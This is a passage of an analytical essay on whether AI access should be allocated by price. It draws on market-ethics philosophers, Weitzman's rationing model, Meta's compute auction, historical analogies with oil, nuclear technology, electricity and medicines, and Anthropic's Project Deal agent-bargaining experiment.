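In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that each kind of good should be distributed by its own rule, which depends on what the good means to the people who share it. Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, gave the examples of medicine distributed by need, honours by desert and higher education by talent. But people disagree about what goods mean. Many Americans think that health care should go mostly to those who buy insurance, and telling them what health care means will not settle the disagreement. Walzer replied in the same publication that no interpretation is final, but that some are deeper and less partisan than others.

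In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990), Elizabeth Anderson set out to explain what makes economic goods different from other goods. She asks how people should value a good, as well as how much. According to Pomona College's *Anderson's criticism of markets*, she thinks market goods suit dealings that are impersonal and self-interested. Only the buyer enjoys the good, the seller responds to what buyers want without asking why, and an unhappy customer leaves instead of arguing for a change. Shoes fit this description, but medical care fits it badly, because a doctor working for a for-profit company may be pressured to order needless procedures for patients who can pay and to give worse care to those who can't.

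Satz (2010), in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, doubts that the meaning of a good says much about whether to sell it. A religious person can buy a Bible without believing that the price measures its worth. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, Debra Satz makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Michael Sandel's worry that markets corrupt certain goods, which she thinks is not much help in deciding when to use a market. She looks instead at how a particular market works. Satz, in *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of her book, lists four warning signs:

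- The market does extreme harm, such as leaving someone destitute.
- It undermines people's standing as equals.
- Some of those affected have *weak agency*, because they lack information or somebody else decides for them.
- One side is much more vulnerable than the other, for example because it urgently needs the good and there are few suppliers.

Under Satz's test, a market in anything can become "noxious" if it shows one of these signs strongly enough, but that does not mean a government should ban it. Better information may remedy weak agency, and a higher income may remedy vulnerability. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets* (2012) wondered whether the test also works for markets that disgust nobody, such as higher education. AI subscriptions are another such market. The test can reasonably extend to them because Satz's signs are matters of degree,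 and she thinks that markets in credit or housing could become more objectionable than markets in sex.

### Legal defence, schooling, entertainment and trading

The four tests mostly give the same result when applied to a particular use of AI. In the table, a use passes if it is acceptable for price alone to decide who gets it.

| Use of AI | Tobin | Walzer | Anderson | Satz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
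| Legal defence | Fails: essential to citizenship | Fails: justice is not for sale | Fails: a client needs loyalty | Fails: all four signs |
| Basic schooling | Fails: essential to citizenship | Fails: every child should have it | Fails: families need a say in it | Fails: weak agency, unequal standing |
| Entertainment | Passes | Passes | Mostly passes | Passes, unless aimed at children |
| Trading | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, apart from effects on outsiders |

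A defendant facing prison would pay almost anything for help and probably can't tell good legal advice from bad. In a market for schooling, the problem is that parents choose for their children and may choose badly. Satz adds that money paid later can't make up for a missing education, because it doesn't turn an adult who cannot read a ballot into a competent voter. But she allows private education alongside a public system. So there is nothing wrong with a family buying an AI tutor for extra practice, unless schools come to rely on tutors that only some families can afford.

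Among entertainment uses of AI, a film generator is much like a cinema ticket, but a lonely person may treat a chatbot as a friend. Anderson's account gives a reason to worry about a friend whose maker profits from longer conversations. That is an objection to how the company designs the chatbot, and allocating subscriptions by lottery instead of price would not address it.

Allocating access by price is acceptable for trading because the buyers are well informed and not desperate. But a trading firm uses the same chips as everyone else, so it can outbid a user whose need is urgent. One model can also do all four kinds of work in an afternoon, so a supplier that wanted different rules for each would have to find out what its customers were doing, which would intrude somewhat on their privacy.

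These tests apply less strongly between countries, whose people don't share a citizenship. Satz's main concern is whether fellow citizens can deal with one another as equals, and Tobin's list includes goods essential to citizenship. But Satz applies her other signs to international trade in toxic waste, where poor countries bargain from weakness, corrupt governments may not represent the people living near the dump, and the harm can last for generations. A poor country that urgently needs a medical model and can buy it from only two or three companies is vulnerable in the same way. So the international case for limiting the role of price is strongest for uses that protect life and health.

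### A trading firm and a rural clinic

On a busy night, a cloud company auctions 20 hours of compute, and the winner pays what it bid. A trading firm bids $600 because it expects to make an extra $700 by using the hours to refine its forecasts. A rural clinic wants the hours to run a model that can read its backlog of 2,000 chest X-rays at 100 an hour. The model would probably find two cancers months sooner than the clinic's one visiting radiologist. The clinic has only $200 to bid, so the trading firm wins the hours.

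The firm's higher bid reflects its budget, not its need. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, worked out when bids are a good guide to need and when they are not. Martin Weitzman, an economist, compared selling a fixed supply with giving everyone an equal ration. He took the ideal share to be what each person would buy if all had the same income, and scored each method by its average squared distance from that ideal. The advantage of price over rationing is then

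V(need) − B²p²V(λ)

V is the variance, or how widely something varies. The first term measures how much people's needs differ. In the second, λ is how much an extra dollar matters to a person, p is the price that clears the market, and B is how strongly demand responds to price. Price does better than rationing when needs vary a lot and incomes do not, and worse when the reverse is true.

Suppose four clinics share 40 hours of access. Two are busy and ideally need 12 hours each, while two are quiet and ideally need 8 each. One busy clinic and one quiet clinic are richer than the other two. With similar budgets, a dollar matters 1.5 times as much to the poorer clinics (λ is 1.2 for them and 0.8 for the richer ones). With unequal budgets, it matters four times as much (1.6 and 0.4). In both cases, B times p is 5.

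| Clinic | Ideal hours | Equal ration | Price, similar budgets | Price, unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, richer | 12 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Quiet, richer | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Busy, poorer | 12 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Quiet, poorer | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| **Average squared error** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Price comes closer to the ideal allocation than rationing does when clinics have similar budgets, but when budgets are unequal, a well-funded clinic with few patients gets more compute than a busy clinic with little money. The budgets of a trading firm and a village clinic probably differ by much more than a factor of four, so an auction open to both is a poor way to find out who needs compute most. An auction among clinics with similar budgets could work well, which suggests setting aside some compute for clinics and letting them bid for it.

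Weitzman's comparison deliberately holds supply fixed and ignores what happens to the money buyers pay, though he warns that where this money goes may be the most important consideration.

### Cash, a quota or a free tier

Someone who wants the clinic's patients to get their scans read could give the clinic money, reserve compute for it, or give every user a small free allowance.

| Remedy | Who gains | Who pays | What goes wrong |
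|---|---|---|---|
| A grant of just over $500 | The clinic, which can get all 20 hours or buy something else; the cloud company, if bids rise | Taxpayers or a donor; the firm loses the hours | Grants to many clinics push up the price |
| A quota of 20 hours at the clinic's price of $200 | The clinic | The cloud company, which earns $400 less; the firm loses the hours | Hours may sit idle or go to the wrong users |
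| Two free hours for everyone | The clinic, which can read its 200 most urgent X-rays; the firm, which needed no help | The cloud company, which earns $120 less if the firm buys the other 16 hours at its usual bid | Most of the backlog remains |

A grant lets the clinic choose how to spend the money. If $500 would help its patients more as a nurse's wages, the clinic can hire the nurse and leave the compute to the firm. But a grant doesn't add any hours of compute. If three clinics each receive $500 and compete for the same night of compute, one pays its grant to the cloud company and the other two keep their money but get no compute.

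A quota gives the clinic its hours without new taxes, but it is rigid. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this problem with petrol rationing. In his example, the government responds to a shortage by giving every family a coupon that can't be sold. A poor family without a car would rather have groceries, and a rich family would gladly buy the coupon, so the ban on resale leaves both worse off. Once resale is legal, the government could get the same result by letting the price rise, taxing the increase and giving the proceeds to the poor. Similarly, in a week with no backlog, the clinic's 20 hours are worth $700 to the firm and nothing to the clinic.

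An example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon can be used to answer Schelling. A starving woman would rather build a monument to her god than eat properly. Someone with a duty to feed her does not have a duty to pay for the monument, because the duty comes from her hunger and not from the strength of her wishes. By the same reasoning, a donor who owes help to the clinic's patients need not pay for a new reception desk. But this supports restricting the grant to health care rather than to AI, because a nurse meets the patients' need as well as a model does, and sometimes better.

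The free tier is the easiest to run, because nobody has to prove a need and no official decides who gets access. It works well for small, routine jobs but poorly for large ones. It would work much better if a smaller model on cheaper chips could read X-rays almost as well, since free users would then take little compute from anyone else. For the clinic's backlog, a grant tied to health care looks best if other suppliers have spare compute. A quota makes more sense in an emergency, when spending more can't add compute in time.

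### What prices pay for

Economists who favour markets would object that the clinic example assumes the 20 hours already exist. Cloud companies invest in chips, buildings and power because customers like the trading firm pay well. The firm's $600 may help to fund the machines that the clinic rents cheaply in two years. A quota that cuts the price to $200 gives cloud companies less reason to build new capacity.

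Tobin himself stressed that the case for a quota depends on whether supply can grow, and Satz accepts the point. If the number of donated kidneys is fixed, a hospital can allocate them by need without reducing the total. If paying for kidneys produced many more of them, the case against paying would be weaker. The supply of compute can't grow much in the short run because data centres take time to build, but high prices this year can lead to more data centres later, as long as sellers can get chips and electricity and don't profit more from keeping compute scarce.

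Quotas also attract people they were not meant for. A trading firm could set up a health-forecasting subsidiary and apply for hours reserved for clinics, and a well-connected private hospital may know the officials who allocate them. Allowing resale reduces the waste but changes who benefits. Weitzman agrees that buyers and sellers of ration tickets are both better off in their own judgment, but he points out that the good may not reach those who need it most.

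The economists add that cash respects people's judgement. Satz reports that many people find it insulting when governments give the poor vouchers for food and housing, as though they could not manage money. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski distinguish objections to a sale from objections to some other wrong in *What the Commodification Debate Is and Is Not About*, a chapter of a book that tries to refute many arguments against putting things up for sale. A market in stolen watches, for example, is wrong because of the theft. An economist might similarly say that the wrong in the clinic's case is its poverty, and that the auction would be unobjectionable if income were fairly distributed.

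Commercial competition has also done more than any sharing scheme to make AI cheap. Companies hoping for profit paid for the models, copied one another's improvements within months and undercut one another's prices. A clinic in 2026 can run free open-weight models on rented chips because many firms competed, and a rule keeping AI out of the market from the start would probably have left the clinic with less access to AI.

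This reply is convincing about how to produce compute and about most uses of it, but less convincing about essential uses, where some objections would remain even if incomes were equal. Satz considers the *Titanic*, which had enough lifeboats for first class but not for the poorest passengers. She asks readers to suppose that all passengers had the same money and some chose cheaper tickets without a lifeboat place. Many people would still object, and she thinks citizens may have a right to a minimum of safety that they can't sign away. That right is compatible with large inequalities above the minimum, such as better cabins for some passengers.

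One practical argument for keeping the rich and the poor on the same service is that people with a better alternative may neglect the basic one. The economist Susanna Loeb studied a system of school funding in which the state gives every district the same grant and districts may add their own money. Rich districts then have less reason to vote for the grant, so it may shrink. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff makes a similar point about ships, whose captain may steer a riskier course if he is sure of a place in the lifeboat. Ministers who use the best AI at home and at work may likewise not notice how bad the free version has become. A government could address this without banning better versions by requiring its own officials to use the basic one for some public business.

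### Meta's auction

In an essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg promises free versions of its AI "accessible to billions of people" and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want to pay for more compute. In his only sentence about the auction, he promises that everyone will get the lowest possible price and that the capacity will go to whatever people "collectively find most valuable".

Meta's promise of a low price has some value. If customers want 150 hours of computing time and Meta has 100, the price has to rise until they want only 100, so the lowest possible price is the one at which demand matches supply. A seller with few rivals could earn more by charging above that price and leaving some chips idle. Meta would give up that option if it kept its promise, and the clinic might benefit from cheap hours on nights when demand is low.

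The other promise holds only if bids measure value, and Weitzman's model shows why they may not. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* objects that an auction measures willingness and ability to pay, so a company training an advertising system could outbid a researcher working on a rare disease. Bids would match what people collectively value only if people had similar amounts to spend, so Zuckerberg's phrase wrongly describes an auction between Meta's richest and poorest customers.

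Fair access therefore depends mostly on the free tier, but Zuckerberg says very little about it in the essay. He doesn't give its size or say whether free users will get the same model as paying ones. He reserves nothing for hospitals, schools or courts, and doesn't say who may bid or whether they may resell what they win. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* also notes that he doesn't specify the auction's parameters, and that his thought experiments skip the case in which everyone has some superintelligence but a few have far more.

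An auction with a free tier would produce that situation. How much it matters depends on the free tier's size and on whether customers can go elsewhere. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, argues that superintelligence for all will never happen if Meta and a few other giants monopolise compute. Competition would help the clinic because a rival could offer a larger allowance.

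Zuckerberg says that compute will always be finite and that every use of it has an opportunity cost. Each free hour is then an hour that Meta can't auction. Meta is most tempted to cut the free allowance when bids are high, which is also when the clinic can least afford to buy. A guaranteed minimum would prevent the clinic from getting two free hours one week and none the next.

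## Comparison with oil, nuclear technology, electricity and medicines

No government would let an auction decide who gets enriched uranium, as one can for computing time. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) propose a test for identifying goods a government shouldn't leave to the market. Their test bears on whether AI is an ordinary commodity. The histories of oil, nuclear technology, electricity and medicines are more useful for predicting what happens when a country gets or is refused access to AI, though they can't establish that anyone has a claim to it.

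### When a good is strategic

Ding and Dafoe define a good's strategic level as a product:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

*Importance* is how much the good adds to a country's economy or armed forces. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller give it too little weight. *Nationalization* here means how far the externality is rivalrous between nations, so that one country gains or loses relative to another, and does not refer to state ownership.

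Because the factors multiply, a low score on any one keeps the total low. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a strategic level of about 0.08, while one that scores 0.6 on all three has a level of about 0.22. Armies need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so machine guns score low on externality. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization because a discovery in one country soon helps doctors in others.

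Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics" by which the externality can arise:

- **Cumulative:** Countries that start early become hard to catch. Chinese makers of aircraft engines had government support but still lagged behind the leaders, because the research is expensive and much of the skill comes from experience.
- **Infrastructure:** The good raises productivity well beyond the firms that pay for it. Railroads did this in nineteenth-century America by letting workers move and farmers sell perishable food in distant cities.
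- **Dependency:** There are few suppliers and few substitutes, so an enemy can cut off the supply. In the First World War, a British blockade stopped Germany from importing nitrates for explosives from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's supply.

Ding and Dafoe rate oil highly on all three logics and regard AI mainly as infrastructure. They comment on nuclear weapons and uranium but don't score nuclear technology as a whole, so the nuclear column below extends their reasoning. The AI column also accounts for the rented and downloadable models that have appeared since they wrote.

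| | Oil | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance** | High: transport, industry and armies run on it | Very high for weapons, modest for power | High: most industries and armed forces can use it |
| **Externality** | High: firms that buy oil ignore the nation's loss if supplies stop | Low for weapons, which governments already manage; higher for reactors and fuel | High: many firms gain from research they did not pay for |
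| **Rivalry between nations** | High: an embargo can target one side | High for weapons, low for power | Mixed: published models help everyone, scarce chips help only their users |
| **Cumulative logic** | Strong: a few large producers dominate | Moderate: enrichment is hard to master | Strong for chips, weaker for uses that build on open research |
| **Infrastructure logic** | Strong | Weak: reactors supply little of the world's energy | Strong |
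| **Dependency logic** | Strong: countries burn it daily and can't store much | Weak for weapons, moderate for fuel | Strong for chips and rented models, weak for downloaded ones |

Nuclear weapons score surprisingly low on externality. Ding and Dafoe suggest this is because governments already take full account of the weapons' effects, so extra attention would have nothing left to fix. "Strategic" in their sense therefore doesn't mean "dangerous", and someone who wants to restrict AI because it could help a terrorist needs a separate argument.

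A ministry that rents an AI model needs its supplier every day, as a power station needs fuel. If it downloads a model instead, it can keep using it without the supplier, much as a state that already has a nuclear weapon doesn't need to keep buying it.

Governments have often applied the label "strategic" too broadly. In the 1980s, American officials worried about Japanese competition counted scales and cash registers in the trade deficit for "high-tech industries". In 1986 the government declared the whole machine tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports, which also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were making the United States less dependent on Japan. Meanwhile, defence planners overlooked rayon until 1988, when a clothing company named Avtex announced that it was closing and they discovered that it was the only producer of a rayon fibre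 their missiles needed. Calling "AI" strategic risks the same mistake, because the term covers both the machines that make advanced chips and a program that drafts emails.

### Oil and the supplier's leverage

For much of the twentieth century, Western companies controlled Middle Eastern oil through *concessions*, contracts that gave a company exclusive rights over a territory. In 1901 the shah of Persia granted the British investor William Knox D'Arcy rights over most of the country for sixty years, in return for £20,000 in cash, the same amount in shares and 16% of the profits. The company that grew out of the concession had the tankers and customers needed to export Persia's oil. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, a British-led boycott stopped nearly all its exports. Two years later, Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister who had nationalised it.

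Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare these concessions with the "sovereign AI" that companies now sell to governments, including data centres, cloud services and language models. They worry that the sellers will decide what sovereignty means. They acknowledge a large difference, which is that oil companies came for a resource already in the ground, while AI companies offer to bring one. But they suspect that AI companies may still extract something from their hosts, and they recommend tracing data as a resource and measuring how much technology the supplier really transfers. Iran's experience suggests testing whether a country could keep a sovereign data centre running and replace its parts if the supplier left.

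Oil-importing countries have been vulnerable too, but cutting off their supply can also give them a reason to fight. Before the Second World War, Japan depended on the United States for 80% of its oil, and Ding and Dafoe judge that the American embargo of 1941 had devastating effects on its forces. But the embargo did not persuade Japan to withdraw from China. Japan attacked the United States that December and then seized oil fields in the Dutch East Indies.

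In October 1973, Arab producers cut their output and placed an embargo on the United States and the Netherlands, among others, for supporting Israel. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Oil is interchangeable enough that companies could supply the embargoed countries from elsewhere, but the cuts in output hurt every importer, including poor countries that had no part in the conflict. The industrialised importers then founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold emergency stocks equal to 90 days of net imports.

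An embargo on AI chips would work more slowly than one on oil, since a country keeps the chips it has and falls behind only as they age. An embargo on a rented model would take effect immediately. A downloaded open-weight model on local machines is the closest equivalent to an emergency oil stock, and a hospital could use one if its foreign service stopped. Unlike a barrel of oil, a substitute model may behave differently from the one it replaces. Yew and colleagues describe how GPT-4's output presented the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicted the South Korean government's position and encouraged efforts to build Korean models.

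Before the First World War, Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, had to choose between coal and oil to fuel its ships. Oil would make them faster and extend their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries. He chose oil, and in 1914 the government bought a controlling share in the company that supplied it. A ministry choosing between a rented frontier model and a weaker local one faces much the same trade-off, but few countries could afford a controlling share in the supplier.

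### Nuclear restraint in exchange for technology

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would hand over dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and many of them discuss the plan's failure. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

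President Eisenhower took a more generous approach in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* credits the initiative with laying the groundwork for later nuclear institutions. One of them was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects civilian facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons (Chatham House, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, 2023).

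The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set up a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, but under Article VI they promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

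Fewer countries built nuclear weapons than many people had feared. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* says that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more countries might have them by 1973. Of the eight, China, India, South Africa and Israel eventually built them, though Israel has never confirmed this and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never built any. The treaty was only part of the reason, because Japan and West Germany also had American military protection.

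India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened controls on the most sensitive equipment. Developing countries have complained ever since that such controls give them less access to peaceful nuclear technology than they were promised in Article IV of the treaty. Many are also unhappy that the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

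A similar bargain for AI would offer access to useful systems in exchange for a promise not to build dangerous ones. It would suit countries that could build a powerful model themselves, because they have something to give up. Chad could not build one, so a pure bargain might offer it very little, even though it has a greater need for better health care. Article IV formally avoids this problem by giving every member the same right to nuclear energy, but that right is worth most to countries that can afford a reactor.

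Timing may be another obstacle to a comparable agreement on AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, argue that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They think the leading AI powers will not reach a similar agreement until they share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

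### Whether compute is more like uranium or oil

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an input that a few countries can deny to everyone else. Finally, AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner.

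The point about AI's wide use is convincing, and it makes restriction more harmful. Refusing to sell a country centrifuges mainly affects its nuclear programme, but refusing it AI also affects its banks, schools and hospitals.

The point about inputs is harder to settle. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, argues that compute is scarce, concentrated and controllable, as oil was in the Second World War. Nvidia designs an estimated 80–95% of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A leading Nvidia chip cost three times as much as its counterpart five years earlier, after adjusting for inflation. In *Digital oil*, a paper in International Affairs, Russell and McGravey (2025) also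 prefer the oil analogy to the nuclear one. They think it is better for understanding production, natural resources and cooperation between governments and companies, and they want international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips.

AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China and that Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with each chip. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched GPT-4 for about a tenth of the training cost. But IAPS points out that developers usually use such savings to train larger models and serve more people. If having less compute were an advantage, as some people suggest when they praise Chinese efficiency, countries would not be competing to import chips.

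AI Frontiers probably overstates the difference between uranium and compute. It describes nuclear materials as finite and geographically concentrated, but Ding and Dafoe note that uranium ore turned out to be plentiful and fairly widespread. Control therefore has to come mostly from enrichment, a difficult step that requires specialised equipment from a small number of suppliers. Advanced chips are also difficult to make and depend on equipment from very few suppliers, so compute resembles enriched uranium in this respect.

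The comparison with nuclear technology is much weaker once a developer has finished training a model. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute but acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that published model weights have no real nuclear parallel. Unlike plutonium, weights can be sent over the internet. Chip controls can limit how many copies of a model a country runs and slow its attempts to train a better one, but they can't take back weights it already has.

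Both sides could agree that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, as AI Frontiers describes them. The controls may also shorten that time. Ding and Dafoe observe that American firms had about half the market for chipmaking equipment, so a ban on sales to China could help their European and Japanese rivals. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded President Trump that year to drop a ban on chip sales to China. Huang argued that Chinese dependence on American designs was better for the United States than having China go without them. A group of security experts and former officials called the reversal a strategic misstep. Huang was treating chips much as Arab producers treated oil, as a product that gives its supplier leverage only over customers who still buy it.

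If AI's strategic value is gradual, AI is easier to share than nuclear technology. An old bomb design is nearly as dangerous to share as a new one, but a government can let other countries use last year's AI model and still keep a lead. AI Frontiers allows for one exception, a superintelligence that gave its creator a lasting advantage. Self-reinforcing growth in AI could have the same effect more gradually, by turning a small lead into one that others can't close.

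### Electricity, and whether inventors or adopters gain most

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories at the end of the century. Factories were built around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, and productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. The Bennett School essay uses this delay to argue that governments should pay more attention to the investments and applications that make AI useful.

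Households also waited a long time for electricity. Private companies wired the cities first because a line to a remote farm cost more and served fewer customers. In the mid-1930s, more than fifty years after Edison's station opened, only about one American farm in ten had electricity. The federal government then began lending money at low interest to farmers' cooperatives, which built the lines, and within about twenty years nearly every farm had power. Farmers still paid for their electricity, so the loans helped deliver an ordinary commodity that the market had been slow to provide. Worldwide, more than 600 million people still have no electricity, and most of them can't use AI either.

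Slow adoption also matters for rivalry between countries. In a 2024 book, Ding argues that the great powers that rose furthest were those that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, whether or not they invented it. The older theory is that a country rises by dominating new industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, while American firms used computers across the economy. Ding thinks the number of ordinary engineers who can apply the technology usually decides the outcome more than the brilliance of a few inventors does.

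In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reviews with a reply from Ding, several scholars challenge his theory. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States, which has a much larger population. He blames Japan's later stagnation, with growth of 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019, on a refusal to reform. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger because its income per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total economy at 71%, compared with 65% for China's economy today. This answers Kang's point about population, but it doesn't rule out that a refusal to reform caused both Japan's slow growth and its slow adoption of computers.

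Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that politicians rarely plan for benefits that take decades to arrive. Identification seems less of a problem for AI, which already has uses in most industries. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers, in which case it could spread without the large supply of engineers that Ding considers essential. They also ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could hold back adoption.

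Their question about foreign platforms matters most for fair access. If adoption determines how well countries do, a country can prosper without a frontier developer, provided it can get good models and train people to use them. Access would then be more valuable than owning an AI company. But a factory owner who bought a dynamo from a foreign firm kept it, and the firm could not turn it off from abroad. The history of electricity therefore supports adopting foreign technology more strongly than it supports renting it.

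### Medicines, forceps and seat belts

Secrecy can also prevent adoption altogether, as it did with the obstetric forceps. The Chamberlen family hid the instrument under surgical drapes to protect their business, and in 1813 a visitor to their former home in Essex found their forceps under the floorboards. Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon, invented a similar device independently and published the details in 1723. Within a decade, doctors were adopting it as standard practice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast this with the three-point seat belt, which Nils Bohlin invented at Volvo in 1959. Volvo took out an "open" patent so that other carmakers could copy the design for free. By the estimates they cite, the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

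Obstetric forceps became available because a rival reinvented them, much as open-weight developers now reproduce what closed models can do. Volvo let other carmakers use its seat belt patent, but people also had to wear the belt. Only about one American in seven did in the early 1980s, and use rose sharply after states began to require it. Similarly, if a company publishes a model, few clinics may use it until someone trains their staff.

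Price was at first the main obstacle to HIV treatment. By 1996 doctors knew that a combination of drugs could keep patients alive, but a year's treatment cost more than $10,000, and most patients lived in countries where almost nobody could afford that. Brazil began to treat its patients for free, partly with drugs made locally. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year. It could do so because Indian law at the time allowed patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves. Millions of people died waiting for treatment before international funds paid for it on a large scale. More than 30 million people now receive it.

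COVID-19 vaccines were scarce as well as expensive. Rich countries ordered most of the early doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. COVAX, an international scheme that aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021, delivered fewer than half of them in time, partly because India stopped exports during its own outbreak. By the end of that year, about three quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, but this did little good in the short term because other manufacturers lacked its know-how and equipment. By the time doses became plentiful in 2022, the most dangerous waves had passed in many places.

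The HIV case is more encouraging for AI when a model is easy to copy. Publishing a model's weights gives other companies more than a patent licence would, because they can run the model immediately and compete on price. A shortage of compute is closer to the vaccine case, because permission to use a technology doesn't create the capacity to supply it. A donor can help in the HIV case by paying for cheap copies, but in a shortage somebody also has to reserve capacity before the rich buy all of it.

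The urgency of the need also matters. HIV treatment that arrived ten years late still saved millions of lives, because patients need it for as long as they live. A vaccine that arrives after a wave of infection has passed is worth much less. Similarly, a model that sorts hospital referrals will still be useful next year, but a model that finds flaws in a bank's software is much less useful if the bank gets it after an attack.

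### What a historical analogy can prove

Hatz defends comparing AI with nuclear technology, even though the two differ greatly. In her view, the comparison can help researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn which policies fail, and take ambitious AI proposals seriously because governments once did the same with nuclear ones. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be very similar, and finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful.

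A single case can also disprove a sweeping claim. Volvo's patent shows that a company can give away a valuable invention and stay in business. But one case can't show how often sharing works, or whether it would work for AI. Hatz notes that history has no direct counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to see how many countries would have built a bomb.

People can also choose the analogy that suits them. An opponent of sharing can cite the Canadian reactor in India, and a supporter can cite the seat belt. Choosing between them requires asking why each case turned out as it did and whether the same cause applies to AI. Sharing the seat belt was safe because nobody can use one as a weapon. A model that reads X-rays is similar, but a model that can design pathogens could be used to make weapons.

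The best comparison may change as models improve. Hatz finds that early studies often looked to the 1940s, when governments first tried to control nuclear technology, while later ones turned more to treaties and inspections. She warns that the most relevant analogy may shift faster than researchers can study it. For example, an open-weight model may resemble a cheap generic drug today, but its successor could be more like enriched uranium.

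## Experiments on unequal access to AI

Researchers can study unequal access by giving some people a better AI model than others, or by giving AI to only some people, and comparing the results. Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other bear mainly on whether AI is an ordinary commodity, because they measure how much an agent is worth when the other side has a better one. Trials that give people AI for work or study bear more on claims to access, because they measure how access affects the people who get it. These trials can show what useful access would have to include, but not whether anyone is owed it.

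### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a small market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. A separate Claude agent for each employee then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting them. Everyone had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

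Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Only one run led to real exchanges, and participants did not learn which until after they had answered a survey. In the real run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, Anthropic's smallest model. The same people offered the same belongings in every run, so Anthropic could compare how a person or an item did with each model.

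| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 percentage points higher | No, narrowly |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |

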